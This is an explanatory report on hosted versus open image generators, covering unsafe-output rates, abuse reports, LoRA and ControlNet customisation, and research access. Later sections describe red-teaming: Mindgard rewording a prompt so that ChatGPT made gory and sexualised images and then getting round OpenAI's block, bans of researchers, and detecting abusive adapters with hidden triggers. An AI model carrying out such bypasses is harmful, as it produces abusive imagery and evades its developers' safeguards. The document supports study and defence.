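Comparisons between a hosted model and an open one rarely keep so much the same. The two usually have different filters, designs and training data, and any of these can change how many unsafe pictures people see. If a generator makes unsafe pictures at rate $g$ and its filters catch a share $c$ of them, users see them at the rate

$$g(1-c)$$

In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, 22% of the pictures generated in standard mode broke policy, but under 1% both broke policy and passed the filters. Comparing the lower figure with the rate for an unfiltered open model would mostly measure the effect of OpenAI's filters.

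Switching off the filters only partly separates the effect of access from the effect of policy. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven publicly available models with all external safeguards disabled. Two were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model, and the other five, including Janus-Pro, were multimodal language models that can also produce images. The researchers collected 1,184 prompts intended to produce unsafe content, generated ten images per prompt with each model, and used an automated classifier to judge all 82,880 images.

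On a set of long, detailed prompts, the diffusion models produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time, compared with between 30% and 61% for the others. These lower rates don't necessarily mean that Stability AI had trained its models more carefully. Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often failed to follow complicated prompts and produced garbled pictures or stray text, which the classifier counted as safe.

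To check this explanation, they took 50 complicated prompts and wrote a harmless version of each. The two diffusion models produced damaged pictures for 80% and 66% of the unsafe prompts, and for almost the same share of the harmless ones. None of the other models exceeded 5.5% on either set. The damage therefore had little to do with the unsafe words. If a share $d$ of pictures are damaged and all of those count as safe, the measured unsafe rate is

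$$(1-d)\,u$$

where $u$ is the unsafe rate among intact pictures. With 80% damaged, a model could score no higher than 20%, even if every intact picture were unsafe. The test used unusually difficult prompts, so the correction would be smaller for ordinary ones.

The results were even more misleading when the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese. Both diffusion models scored zero because they couldn't understand the prompts, while Janus-Pro still produced unsafe pictures about 20% of the time. Training a model to understand Chinese could therefore make it look more dangerous on this test.

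Leng and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the multimodal models' better understanding of language. That explanation is well supported, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training data. Creţu and colleagues isolated the effect of filtering more cleanly because their paired models differed only in the training images. Few researchers can afford to train such pairs at the scale of a large commercial model, and only a hosted model's developer can switch off its filters for a test.

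### What open release adds to the risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model openly depends on what people could do without the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it. An analyst should specify a threat, estimate how serious it would be without open models, and consider how well existing defences cope. The next steps are to present evidence of what open models add, assess how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and state the assumptions made. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, Kapoor and colleagues found existing research insufficient to measure the added risk.

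The case is stronger for sexual images of real people, at least if the comparison is with the tools of early 2022. Kamachee and colleagues write that making a convincing fake in Photoshop took time and skill, and that earlier AI tools were unreliable or difficult to use. DALL·E 2 produced realistic pictures but had strict limits. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach a model what a particular person looked like from three to five photographs. DreamBooth changes the model, so it requires either the weights or a host willing to do the training. Other developers soon built interfaces that people without technical skill could use.

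Kamachee and colleagues draw their conclusion about video generators, where they see the same pattern returning. They argue that developers contribute to foreseeable and avoidable harm if they train a realistic model without effectively filtering sexual content, add too few safeguards afterwards and then release the weights. They object to careless open release rather than open release in general, and also say that open models help safety research and spread power more widely, citing Kapoor and colleagues. The disagreement is mainly about how much evidence of added harm anyone should need before expecting developers to take precautions.

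Kamachee and colleagues use the name "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the argument that one more careful developer will make no difference because such models are already available. They reply, as they do when defending the filtering of training data, that small obstacles still deter casual users. They also argue that early releases shape later ones. LAION published its large image collection in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many generators on the original, and people still use some of them. But this example also supports the cat-out-of-the-bag argument, because a later correction does little to models that people already have.

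The objection is strongest when a new model is no better or easier to use than an old one. Someone who already has Stable Diffusion 1.5 gains little from another unguarded generator of the same quality. But the first developer to openly release a model that makes realistic video can't make this objection, because Stable Diffusion is no substitute for it. The objection also overlooks the combined effect of several releases. If ten companies release similar unguarded models, each can truthfully say that removing its own would change almost nothing, even though removing all ten would change a great deal.

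Grok provides some evidence that ease of use matters. Open models had been free to download for more than three years, and dedicated undressing sites already existed. Yet the leading sites were producing at most a few hundred images an hour when Grok was producing thousands, so most of Grok's output can't have come from users simply moving over from those sites. Some users may have stopped running models at home, where nobody could count their images, but more likely many had never bothered to make such images until all it took was a public reply on X. This supports Kamachee and colleagues' argument that small obstacles are valuable, but it also shows that a hosted service can remove those obstacles faster than an open release can.

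A developer can also correct a mistaken judgement about marginal risk more easily when it hosts the model. xAI badly underestimated the danger but reduced it within weeks. A developer that makes the same mistake with downloadable weights can improve only its next model, so it has more reason to test before release.

### Reports to the US child-protection centre

Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in US reports as evidence that abuse grew after image models were released in 2022. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase open models caused. NCMEC began tracking these reports only in January 2023, so there is no count from before Stable Diffusion's release for comparison.

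The reports also cover much more than generated pictures. NCMEC includes chats and other activity in which AI had some connection to child exploitation, and Kamachee and colleagues note that the 2024 figures include guides to grooming children. Readers can't tell from the counts which model someone used or whether it was hosted.

The 2025 figures show that the totals can mislead. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports that year, but 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained no information that investigators could act on. Amazon had been scanning AI training data. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had deliberately set a low threshold for reporting, which produced many false positives. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, quotes Amazon as saying that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's reports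 accounted for 380,000 of the nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of the year.

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, still roughly six times the 2024 total. NCMEC says more than 7,000 of these involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and more than 30,000 involved users who had tried to generate it from an upload. Those categories are closer to what people usually imagine when they hear the total, but their counts also depend on who checks for such material. OpenAI made an estimated 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, according to MediaPost, citing Wired. That could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection.

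A hosting company can check uploads and report the people who send them. Abuse by someone running an open model at home goes unreported unless another person finds the pictures. A rise in reports from hosted services may therefore reflect their monitoring more than where most of the abuse takes place.

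## What users can change in hosted and downloadable models

Anyone with access to a model's weights can retrain it, whether to use it for abuse or to teach it an illustration style missing from its training data. Users of a hosted model can't change the weights, but the host can give them a good deal of control in other ways, and hosts differ widely in how much they give.

### The controls in late 2026

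Developers who use OpenAI's API can write a prompt of up to 32,000 characters, set the picture's size, quality, background and file format, and choose between two levels of moderation, according to OpenAI's *Create image*. In November, the company added animated GIFs, a setting for how much computation goes into planning the picture, and edits guided by markup, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The API doesn't let developers set the seed, sampler or guidance strength, or attach an adapter. The table lists the main controls, from those that leave the model unchanged to those that alter it most.

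| Control | What it changes | Hosted examples | Does the user need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The description | All services | No |
| Reference image | Shows the model a subject or style | OpenAI, Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 flex | No |
| Seed | The starting noise | FLUX.2 flex, but not OpenAI | No, if the host offers it |
| Sampler | The rule for removing noise at each step | Not OpenAI | No, if the host offers it |
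| Guidance strength | How hard the prompt steers the picture | FLUX.2 flex, but not OpenAI | No, if the host offers it |
| Structural guide | Outline, pose or depth | OpenAI accepts sketches and masks, but not a ControlNet | Yes, unless a host runs the guide |
| LoRA adapter | Adds a small trained file | Civitai's trainer, but not OpenAI | Yes, unless a host does the training |
| Full retraining | Any or all of the weights | Not OpenAI | Yes |
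| Merging | Blends the weights of several models | Not OpenAI | Yes |

Many settings are missing from OpenAI's list because of product decisions, not because the models are hosted. FLUX.2 flex is available only as a hosted model, yet Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* documents a guidance setting from 1.5 to 10, an adjustable number of steps, and up to eight reference images. Magnific's *Black Forest Labs FLUX.2 [flex]* lists up to four reference images, a seed, and six levels of moderation for the same model on another host. The sampler is a less clear case. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, older GPT Image models began by producing image tokens, so a setting designed for diffusion models may have no counterpart in them.

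The seed matters most to people who experiment. With the same weights, seed and settings, a model on a private machine will produce the same picture again, or very nearly. A user can then change one word of the prompt and see its effect. If the user can't fix the seed, two pictures from an identical prompt will differ, so the user has to make several pictures from each version of the prompt before drawing any conclusion.

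A host can also remove a control. OpenAI's API once let users choose between a "vivid" and a "natural" style. OpenAI dropped that setting along with the DALL·E models and now tells users to describe the style in the prompt.

### Guidance strength

Guidance strength is the number $w$ that multiplies the difference a caption makes to the model's noise estimate. Cloudflare describes a trade-off between following the prompt and realism, which matches the garish pictures Saharia and colleagues got from Imagen at high settings. High guidance also makes the images less varied.

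The reason is easier to see with probabilities. Let $p(x)$ be how common a picture $x$ is in general, and $p(c \mid x)$ how likely the caption $c$ is for that picture. Guidance makes the model favour pictures roughly in proportion to

$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

Suppose the prompt is "a lighthouse", and two sorts of picture are equally common: a striped tower on a cliff, and the view from inside a lamp room. The caption has a probability of 0.8 for the tower and 0.4 for the lamp room. When $w$ is 1, towers come up twice as often. When $w$ is 5, they come up $2^5$, or 32, times as often, and the user may never see a lamp room at all. (The formula is only approximate, because the model applies guidance to noisy images at every step and not to finished ones.)

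A user who can set $w$ might keep it low while looking for ideas and raise it once the picture has to match a script, but other users get whatever compromise the company chose. *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, an essay on gwern.net, makes a similar complaint about DALL·E 2, which often muddled scenes with several objects. In an example from OpenAI's paper, an earlier generator called GLIDE was better at putting the right colour on the right object, though one pair of prompts isn't much of a test. The essay suggests offering GLIDE as an option, so that users could lay out a scene with it and finish the picture in DALL·E 2. OpenAI could have done this without releasing any weights.

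### Structural guides

Poses are hard to specify in words. ControlNet, which researchers at Stanford University released in early 2023, lets a user supply an outline, a stick figure or a depth map for the image to follow. The method copies part of the diffusion network and trains the copy on pictures paired with their outlines or poses. The copy's output feeds into the original network through connections whose weights start at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. The original weights don't change, but ControlNet needs access to the network's internal layers, which a hosted API doesn't normally expose.

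Hosted services offer looser equivalents. ChatGPT's Sketch feature, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, turns a rough drawing into a finished image, and users can use a mask to mark the part of a picture they want to edit. OpenAI still warns that its models may have trouble placing elements precisely when the layout matters.

### Teaching a model something new

DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on only three to five pictures of a subject and ties the subject to a rare word, which the user then puts in prompts. Training on so few pictures can make the model lose the variety within a category, so that every dog looks like the user's dog. To prevent this, DreamBooth also trains on ordinary pictures of dogs that the model generated before fine-tuning. The original version produces a complete new model for each subject, so ten characters based on Stable Diffusion's 4.2-gigabyte file would take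 up 42 gigabytes.

A LoRA adapter is much smaller. A diffusion model contains many large grids of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter every number in a matrix $W$. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves $W$ alone, trains two narrow matrices called $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and the adapter has a rank of 8, then $B$ is 1,024 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,024. Their product is the same size as $W$, but training has to set only

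$$(1{,}024 \times 8) + (8 \times 1{,}024) = 16{,}384$$

numbers in place of 1,048,576, or about 1.6%. The rank limits how many independent patterns of change the adapter can make. A higher rank can capture a more complicated style, but it makes a bigger file and gives the adapter more room to memorise its training pictures.

LoRA made training possible on home computers by reducing the memory it needs. Training software commonly stores three extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. For this one matrix, that means about 3.1 million extra numbers with full fine-tuning and about 49,000 with LoRA. If the 1.6% ratio held across all of Stable Diffusion, the adapter would take up about 66 megabytes, small enough to share casually. Hawkins and colleagues found that making an adapter takes at most a few dozen photographs and as little as 15 minutes.

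The original model still has to fit in memory during LoRA training. NeuroCanvas, a hobbyist site, recommends a graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory for training SDXL adapters, though smaller batches need less. Training adapters for FLUX.2 dev is much harder because the model is about 64 gigabytes uncompressed.

Users can also turn an adapter up or down, or combine two. With one adapter for a character and another for a style, the new matrix might be

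$$W' = W + 0.8\,B_1A_1 + 0.6\,B_2A_2$$

Merging combines whole models, usually by taking a weighted average of their matrices. It works best when both models derive from the same original, because corresponding numbers in their matrices then have similar functions. The results are hard to predict, and people mostly find good mixtures by trial and error.

### One comic by two routes

An artist who makes linocut prints might want a 120-panel comic about a lighthouse keeper in the style of her own prints. She needs the keeper to look the same throughout and the panels to show the gouge marks of a linocut, which an image generator may well smooth into ordinary ink lines.

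On a hosted service, she could follow the method in OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*:

1. Upload a few prints as style references and make one clear picture of the keeper against a plain background.
2. For each panel, attach that picture, describe the new scene, and repeat the details that must stay the same, such as his coat and beard.
3. Correct one thing at a time, and check the whole picture after each edit.
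4. If part of a panel must stay identical, paste the approved edit into the original with ordinary software.

A real project gives some idea of how many attempts she would need. Tucker (2026), in *Consistent Character Images Step by Step*, used Google's Nano Banana 2 to make photo-style scenes of one man for a blog post about camera angles. Tucker made nine images and kept four. The first had an impossible half-bench in front of the man, and a request to extend the grass produced an odd patch under his seat. But he stayed recognisable, and a request for a view over his shoulder worked on the first try.

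At that rate, 120 panels would take 270 attempts. OpenAI lists a portrait-shaped picture from GPT Image 2 at $0.041 in medium quality and $0.165 in high, so the comic would cost about $11 or $45, plus a charge for the prompts and reference images. The newer models cost the same per token but may use a different number of tokens. This estimate relies on only nine pictures of a man in a park, and a linocut could easily need more attempts.

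The artist's other option is to train an adapter:

1. Collect 20 to 30 prints or drawings of the keeper from different angles.
2. Caption each one with an invented name for him, and describe everything that should vary, such as his pose and the weather. Training will then tend to link the name to whatever the captions leave out.
3. Train an adapter for a model such as SDXL, on her own graphics card or on Civitai.
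4. Save several versions during training and compare them using the same prompts and seeds.
5. Make the panels, using ControlNet where a pose has to match her layout.

A user who already has the necessary graphics card can train an adapter for a downloadable model without a subscription, and extra attempts take only time and electricity. Anyone who doesn't want to do the training can pay another Civitai user to make the adapter. The site holds the payment until the buyer accepts the result, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*.

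| | Hosted | Own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first panel | One good reference picture | 20 to 30 captioned drawings, then training |
| Equipment | A web browser or API account | A card with about 12 GB, or a hosted trainer |
| Cost of 270 attempts | About $11 to $45, plus input charges | Electricity, once she has the card |
| Likely faults | The keeper's face or coat drifts, or the linocut look fades | Every panel repeats a pose from the training drawings, or two characters blend |
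| Other trouble | A filter blocks a shipwreck scene | The adapter works only with related models |

She also has to draw the keeper 20 times before an adapter can reduce how much she has to draw. If she chooses FLUX.2 dev, she should read its non-commercial licence before selling the comic.

For a single short comic, it's better to start with the hosted model, since she could find out in an afternoon whether it works. An adapter makes more sense for a long series, or if the hosted model keeps losing the gouge marks. She doesn't have to choose at the start, because Black Forest Labs lets people test hosted FLUX.2 models in a browser and also offers weights from the same family for download.

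### A company that took the open route

Character.ai, an app where millions of people chat with fictional characters, faced the same problem. It further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image to make comics and other pictures. Its account, *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), describes models that can put characters from different sources into one scene in a single style. They also recognise 245 camera positions, which combine five distances, seven horizontal angles and seven vertical angles. Comic pages have a separate model because they need legible text and continuity between panels.

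Character.ai gives three reasons why a closed API would not have met its needs. It wanted to get pictures within seconds, pay far less for them, and control the whole process, from choosing the training images to running the finished model. The claim about control is true almost by definition. The claim about speed is weaker, since OpenAI reports that its Flare model can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Character.ai gives no prices to check the claim about cost against, and it supports its comparisons with sample pictures but no scores.

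Character.ai users tap a button to generate an image, and the app writes the prompt from their chat. They don't get the model's weights, so for them it is a hosted model like ChatGPT's, even though it began as a public download.

### How much people experiment

Civitai's figures are the best available measure of user-made models, though they leave out models that people train and keep on their own computers. Users trained 445,600 LoRA adapters on the site in 2024, about 1,200 a day, by Civitai's count. They published 320,300 models and other resources that year, so even if all of these were adapters trained on the site, at least 125,000 adapters stayed private. Many people evidently train an adapter for their own use, or try one and discard it.

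RunPod, which rents graphics processors to Civitai, quotes one of the site's engineers as saying that Civitai had trained 868,069 "unique LoRAs" in the previous month, nearly twice its total for all of 2024. RunPod doesn't date the remark, so activity may have grown sharply since 2024, or the two companies may be counting different things. For example, a single training run can save several versions of a LoRA, and counting each one would inflate the total. RunPod was also advertising its own service, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

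Civitai also counted 599.6 million images and videos made on its own servers in 2024. (Kamachee and colleagues describe these as downloads, but Civitai lists downloads separately, at 291.4 million.) So a large share of what people do with open models happens on somebody else's hardware. Open weights benefit these users by giving them a wide choice of altered models, which a site can host without the original developer's involvement.

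None of these counts measures originality. A thousand adapters for the same cartoon character would add little to knowledge of image generation, and some of the models counted are abusive models of real people. A better measure would be how many methods from hobbyists and outside researchers ended up in commercial products, but there seems to be no systematic study of this.

Open weights seem to have done more to spread the main techniques than to produce them. Google researchers developed DreamBooth and demonstrated it on Imagen, which the public couldn't use, but outsiders had it working on Stable Diffusion within weeks. Microsoft researchers developed LoRA for language models in 2021. University researchers developed ControlNet on Stable Diffusion, which they could do because the weights were public. All three became everyday tools because people could apply them to a model they already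 had.

Some hosted features resemble what users of open models were doing years earlier. In August 2022, four years before OpenAI launched Sketch, Willison described tools that turned a crude sketch into a finished scene. Ideogram, which sells a hosted service, now advertises custom image models and consistent characters, and lists Ideogram 4 as open source. These similarities don't prove that hosted services borrowed from users of open models, because customers want consistent characters regardless of what hobbyists do, and software for turning sketches into pictures is older than Stable Diffusion.

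### What hosted services do better

Most people who want a picture don't want to adjust samplers. They can describe the picture to ChatGPT on a phone and ask for changes in ordinary language. OpenAI has also added templates for posters and other common formats, comments that users can place on the part of an image they want to change, and a way to share the prompt with the picture.

OpenAI's users now make 4 billion images a week, or about as many every 25 hours as Civitai produced in all of 2024. This comparison excludes images made with open models on private machines and uses figures from different years, 2024 and 2026, but neither is likely to account for the whole difference.

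Better language understanding has also made some of the technical controls less necessary. Tucker changed the camera angle with one sentence and a reference picture. A Stable Diffusion user in 2023 might have needed a ControlNet and a pose drawing to do the same. Users still often complain about consistency. In a LinkedIn poll that Tucker ran, 38% of respondents said they struggled with it, while hardly anyone needed help getting started. Her followers, many of whom presumably design training courses, aren't typical of the public, but OpenAI also concedes that its models sometimes fail to keep recurring characters the same.

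An adapter still works better than reference images for a style that a model's training data barely covers. Reference images give the model a few examples to imitate for one request, while an adapter trained on 30 drawings changes how the model draws in every request that uses it.

### How long a model stays usable

An artist who spends years on a comic may want the last chapter to match the first, but the company hosting an image model can withdraw it before the comic is finished. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from the API on 12 May 2026, and recommended gpt-image-1 or gpt-image-1-mini as replacements. It shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026 and scheduled 1 December as the last day for gpt-image-1-mini. A developer who moved to gpt-image-1 when OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 would have had to move again within five and a half months.

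A newer model isn't always an adequate substitute for an older one. In *OpenAI is making a huge mistake by deprecating DALL-E-3*, a post on the company's forum, a user praised gpt-image-1 as a great model but complained that it could not do what DALL·E 3 did, and gave a prompt for a dragon above a green valley as an example. Other people might prefer the newer model's dragon, but someone halfway through illustrating a book needs images that match the earlier ones, even if the newer model scores higher on leaderboards.

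ChatGPT users also lost DALL·E. *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*, a Tom's Guide article, urged them to download any pictures they wanted to keep.

Companies have sound reasons to retire old models, which take up expensive hardware and may have safety faults. But an artist who has trained an adapter on a set of drawings is better off with a model she can download. If she keeps copies of the base model, her adapter and the software that runs them, no company can end her project by withdrawing the model. She has to keep that software working on newer computers. Her adapter also won't work on a model with a different design, so if she wants the next model's improvements, she will have to train a new adapter on the same drawings.

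## Who can study failures, and with what access

A model that never changes is useful to researchers as well as artists, because others can repeat an experiment on it years later. But much research doesn't need a copy of the model. Creţu and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets people send prompts and see the results, from white-box access, which also lets them choose the starting noise and alter the weights. Hosted services normally give only black-box access. Some let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. OpenAI has done this with GPT-4o, but doesn't offer it for its image generators.

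| Question | What a researcher needs | Can a hosted service provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model stereotype people? | Thousands of pictures | Yes, for a fee |
| Does it copy its training images? | Up to millions of pictures, and the training images to compare them with | Only if the developer shares the training images |
| Did the training data include illegal material? | The dataset, or its list of links | Only if the developer shares it |
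| What inside the model causes a failure, and how could someone repair it? | The weights | Only if the developer lets the researcher in |
| Has someone adapted the model for abuse? | The adapter and the original model | Rarely, since few hosts accept adapters |

### Stereotypes, copied pictures and training data

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) studied stereotypes using only generated pictures. The team made about 96,000 with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, from prompts that named either an occupation or a person's gender and ethnicity. A generated person has no real gender or ethnicity, so the team grouped portraits by visual similarity and checked which groups the pictures of each occupation resembled. All three models under-represented marginalised people. DALL·E 2 did worst, showing white men 97% of the time for jobs such as CEO and director.

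This method works equally well on hosted and open models, although it can't show whether DALL·E 2's results came from its weights or from prompt rewriting. Journalists can do similar work. In March 2025, WIRED reviewed hundreds of clips from Sora, OpenAI's hosted video generator, and found that they showed pilots and chief executives as men and flight attendants and receptionists as women.

Finding copied training images takes far more computing. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, because a model is most likely to memorise repeated images. They ran each image's caption 500 times with different starting noise. If many of the 500 pictures came out almost identical, the model had probably memorised an image, so the researchers compared them with the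 original. From 175 million generated pictures they recovered 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 training images tested, and the rate would be lower for images that appear less often in the training data.

The researchers could also test Google's unreleased Imagen, because several of them worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind. Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 training images with the most duplicates, which they considered a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. It also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. On this evidence, the closed model copied training images more often, and nobody outside Google could have discovered that.

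In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied newer generators that build a picture piece by piece, and recovered 698 training images from one of them. They could confirm each match because both the weights and the training images were public. The total isn't comparable with Carlini and colleagues' 109, because the two teams used different models and search methods.

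Some failures can be found in the training data without using a model. LAION-5B, which was used to train Stable Diffusion, lists more than 5 billion links to images, with captions and LAION's estimate of how likely each image is to be unsafe. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, used those estimates to select suspicious links and had a hash-matching service check them, so that he didn't have to view or store the images. He found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

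Thiel could do this because LAION had published its list. No outsider could run the same check on the data behind DALL·E 2, so the lack of a similar scandal there is little evidence of what the data contained. Open datasets can also spread illegal images. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding more than 120 images of known victims in a public dataset of about 700,000 pictures. Safety researchers had been downloading the dataset to build nudity detectors without knowing it contained illegal images.

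### What the weights add

With the weights, a researcher can measure how much work it takes to make a model fail as well as how often it fails. Creţu and colleagues express the work as the time an abuser would need:

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $Q$ is the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. In the paper's tests, retraining took 16 minutes. If each picture then took five seconds to make and check, and success took 12 attempts, the whole job would take 17 minutes, nearly all of it retraining. Someone with only black-box access usually can't alter the model, so $t_1$ is zero and the only measurable obstacle is the number of attempts.

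The formula also shows why hosted and open models need different defences. Creţu and colleagues say the developer of a hosted model should try to make $Q$ very large, while the developer of an open model should try to make altering the model about as slow as training a new one. Neither developer can prove that it has succeeded, because nobody can try every prompt or every way of retraining a model.

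Researchers also need the weights to repair a failure. Li and colleagues, for example, needed them to build PATRONUS, which is designed to resist retraining. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that companies could let auditors inspect the weights under secure conditions, without releasing them to the public. This would protect the company's model and keep it away from abusers, but the company would still choose its auditors unless a law or regulator did so.

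### Fees, terms and account bans

Research on a hosted model can be expensive. At OpenAI's price of $0.041 for a medium-quality picture, an audit the size of *Stable Bias* would cost about $3,900, which many universities could afford, but a study of 175 million pictures would cost about $7.2 million. Running the larger study on a downloaded model would also take a lot of computing. At two seconds a picture, one graphics card would need about 11 years.

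The terms of service can be a bigger obstacle, because anyone testing whether a filter works has to try to bypass it. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

In late 2023, Reid Southen, an artist who works on films, showed that Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, sometimes when the prompt didn't name the film. Midjourney banned him after he posted his first results, and later banned other accounts he opened to continue the research. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the work in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), where they wrote that Midjourney did not refund his subscriptions.

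In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, which spread widely on Twitter. He said he then lost access to the service. Although people often compare the two cases, Southen's ban is more worrying because it interrupted work that exposed a fault in the product. Higgins was amusing himself rather than testing safeguards, and a company has an understandable reason to object to realistic fake news pictures of a politician.

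Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to make two commitments:

- a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults;
- a technical safe harbour, under which the company would not suspend those people's accounts for the research.

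Researchers need protection from account suspension as well as a promise not to sue, since that promise is little use to someone who can no longer log in. But researchers are hard to tell from abusers, who may send the same prompts and could easily claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies either let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance or offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting would be safer for the company, but it could exclude someone like Southen, who found the problem without a university's backing.

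### Mindgard's report to OpenAI

In May 2026, the British security company Mindgard told OpenAI that ChatGPT would produce gory and sexualised pictures in response to a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt. Mindgard received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC asked about the problem in June, and the researchers said further small changes to the prompt still worked.

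The apparent block suggests that OpenAI didn't ignore the report, despite the automated reply. But Mindgard could find out what the company had done only by trying again. Media attention seems to have brought a stronger response than the original report did, which puts researchers without press contacts at a disadvantage.

Black-box access also limited what Mindgard could learn. Jim Nightingale, who found the problem, believes the pictures reflect OpenAI's training data, but he would need access to that data to check. His colleague Peter Garraghan was troubled that the prompt hadn't specified a subject and the violent details had come from the system. From outside, he couldn't tell whether the chat model or the image generator had added them. The BBC report describes several pictures but gives no failure rate, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary user might get a violent one.

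The BBC saw some of the pictures and withheld the prompt. Withholding it makes the attack harder to copy, but also stops other researchers from checking the result. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from publicity, so an independent check would be valuable.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting faults in AI systems and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. Mindgard's work gives the idea some support, because the technique the firm used on Grok in July had also worked on ChatGPT. A central body could have warned both companies at once and recorded when each replied.

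### Why the law restricts testing for CSAM

Researchers can test whether an image generator will make violent pictures by asking it for some, but with CSAM the attempt itself may be a crime. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, note that US law forbids trying to generate it, regardless of intent or whether the attempt succeeds. The law applies to downloaded models run on a private machine as much as to models on a company's servers. On a hosted service, the researcher also risks a ban and a report to the child-protection authorities.

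Researchers can use harmless substitutes, such as Creţu and colleagues' pictures of children wearing glasses, to test whether a defence stops a model from combining two ideas. These tests don't measure how often the model would produce actual abuse images.

Criminal liability also prevented developers from testing their own models, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). A tester could commit an offence by inadvertently producing an illegal image, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) said that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

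Britain has passed a law that could allow such tests. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister create legal defences for authorised testers. These testers could investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or test whether a general tool can produce it. The defences could cover offences such as making indecent images of children, creating fake intimate images of adults and possessing extreme pornography.

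The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it authorises nobody by itself. The minister first has to make regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition. The government also planned a group of experts to design protections against leaks and support the testers' wellbeing. Nightingale's reaction shows why testers need that support. He said ChatGPT's pictures, which showed only adults, had left him "shaken, and in tears".

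The government named AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It's less clear how easily an independent academic could qualify. Authorised testers could examine a downloadable model on their own equipment, but section 111 doesn't require a company to give them access to a hosted one. Without the company's cooperation, its filters and account checks could end the test early.

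The same Act bans image generators adapted for CSAM, as the government proposed in 2025, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The ban closes a gap in the law, which already covered the images but not the altered models. A British researcher who wants to test a detector on real examples of such models will need the new defence just to hold them.

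### Auditing an adapter without making a picture

Model-sharing sites need a way to recognise abusive LoRA adapters without running them, because descriptions are a poor guide. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site, of which only 21% came with a detailed training record. Uploaders can also falsify or delete these records. Testing with ordinary prompts can miss an abusive adapter too, since it may respond only to a secret word that the moderator doesn't know.

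Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing. It examines what an adapter does to a model's internal calculations:

1. Attach the adapter to its base model and feed in random noise, with no prompt.
2. Let the model go through its usual noise-removal steps, and record the numbers in some of its internal layers.
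3. Average these numbers over the steps, then over hundreds of different noise samples.
4. Give the averages to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters of known types.

The method never runs the decoder, so it produces no images. In principle, it works because an adapter trained on one kind of image shifts the model's internal responses in a characteristic direction, even without a prompt.

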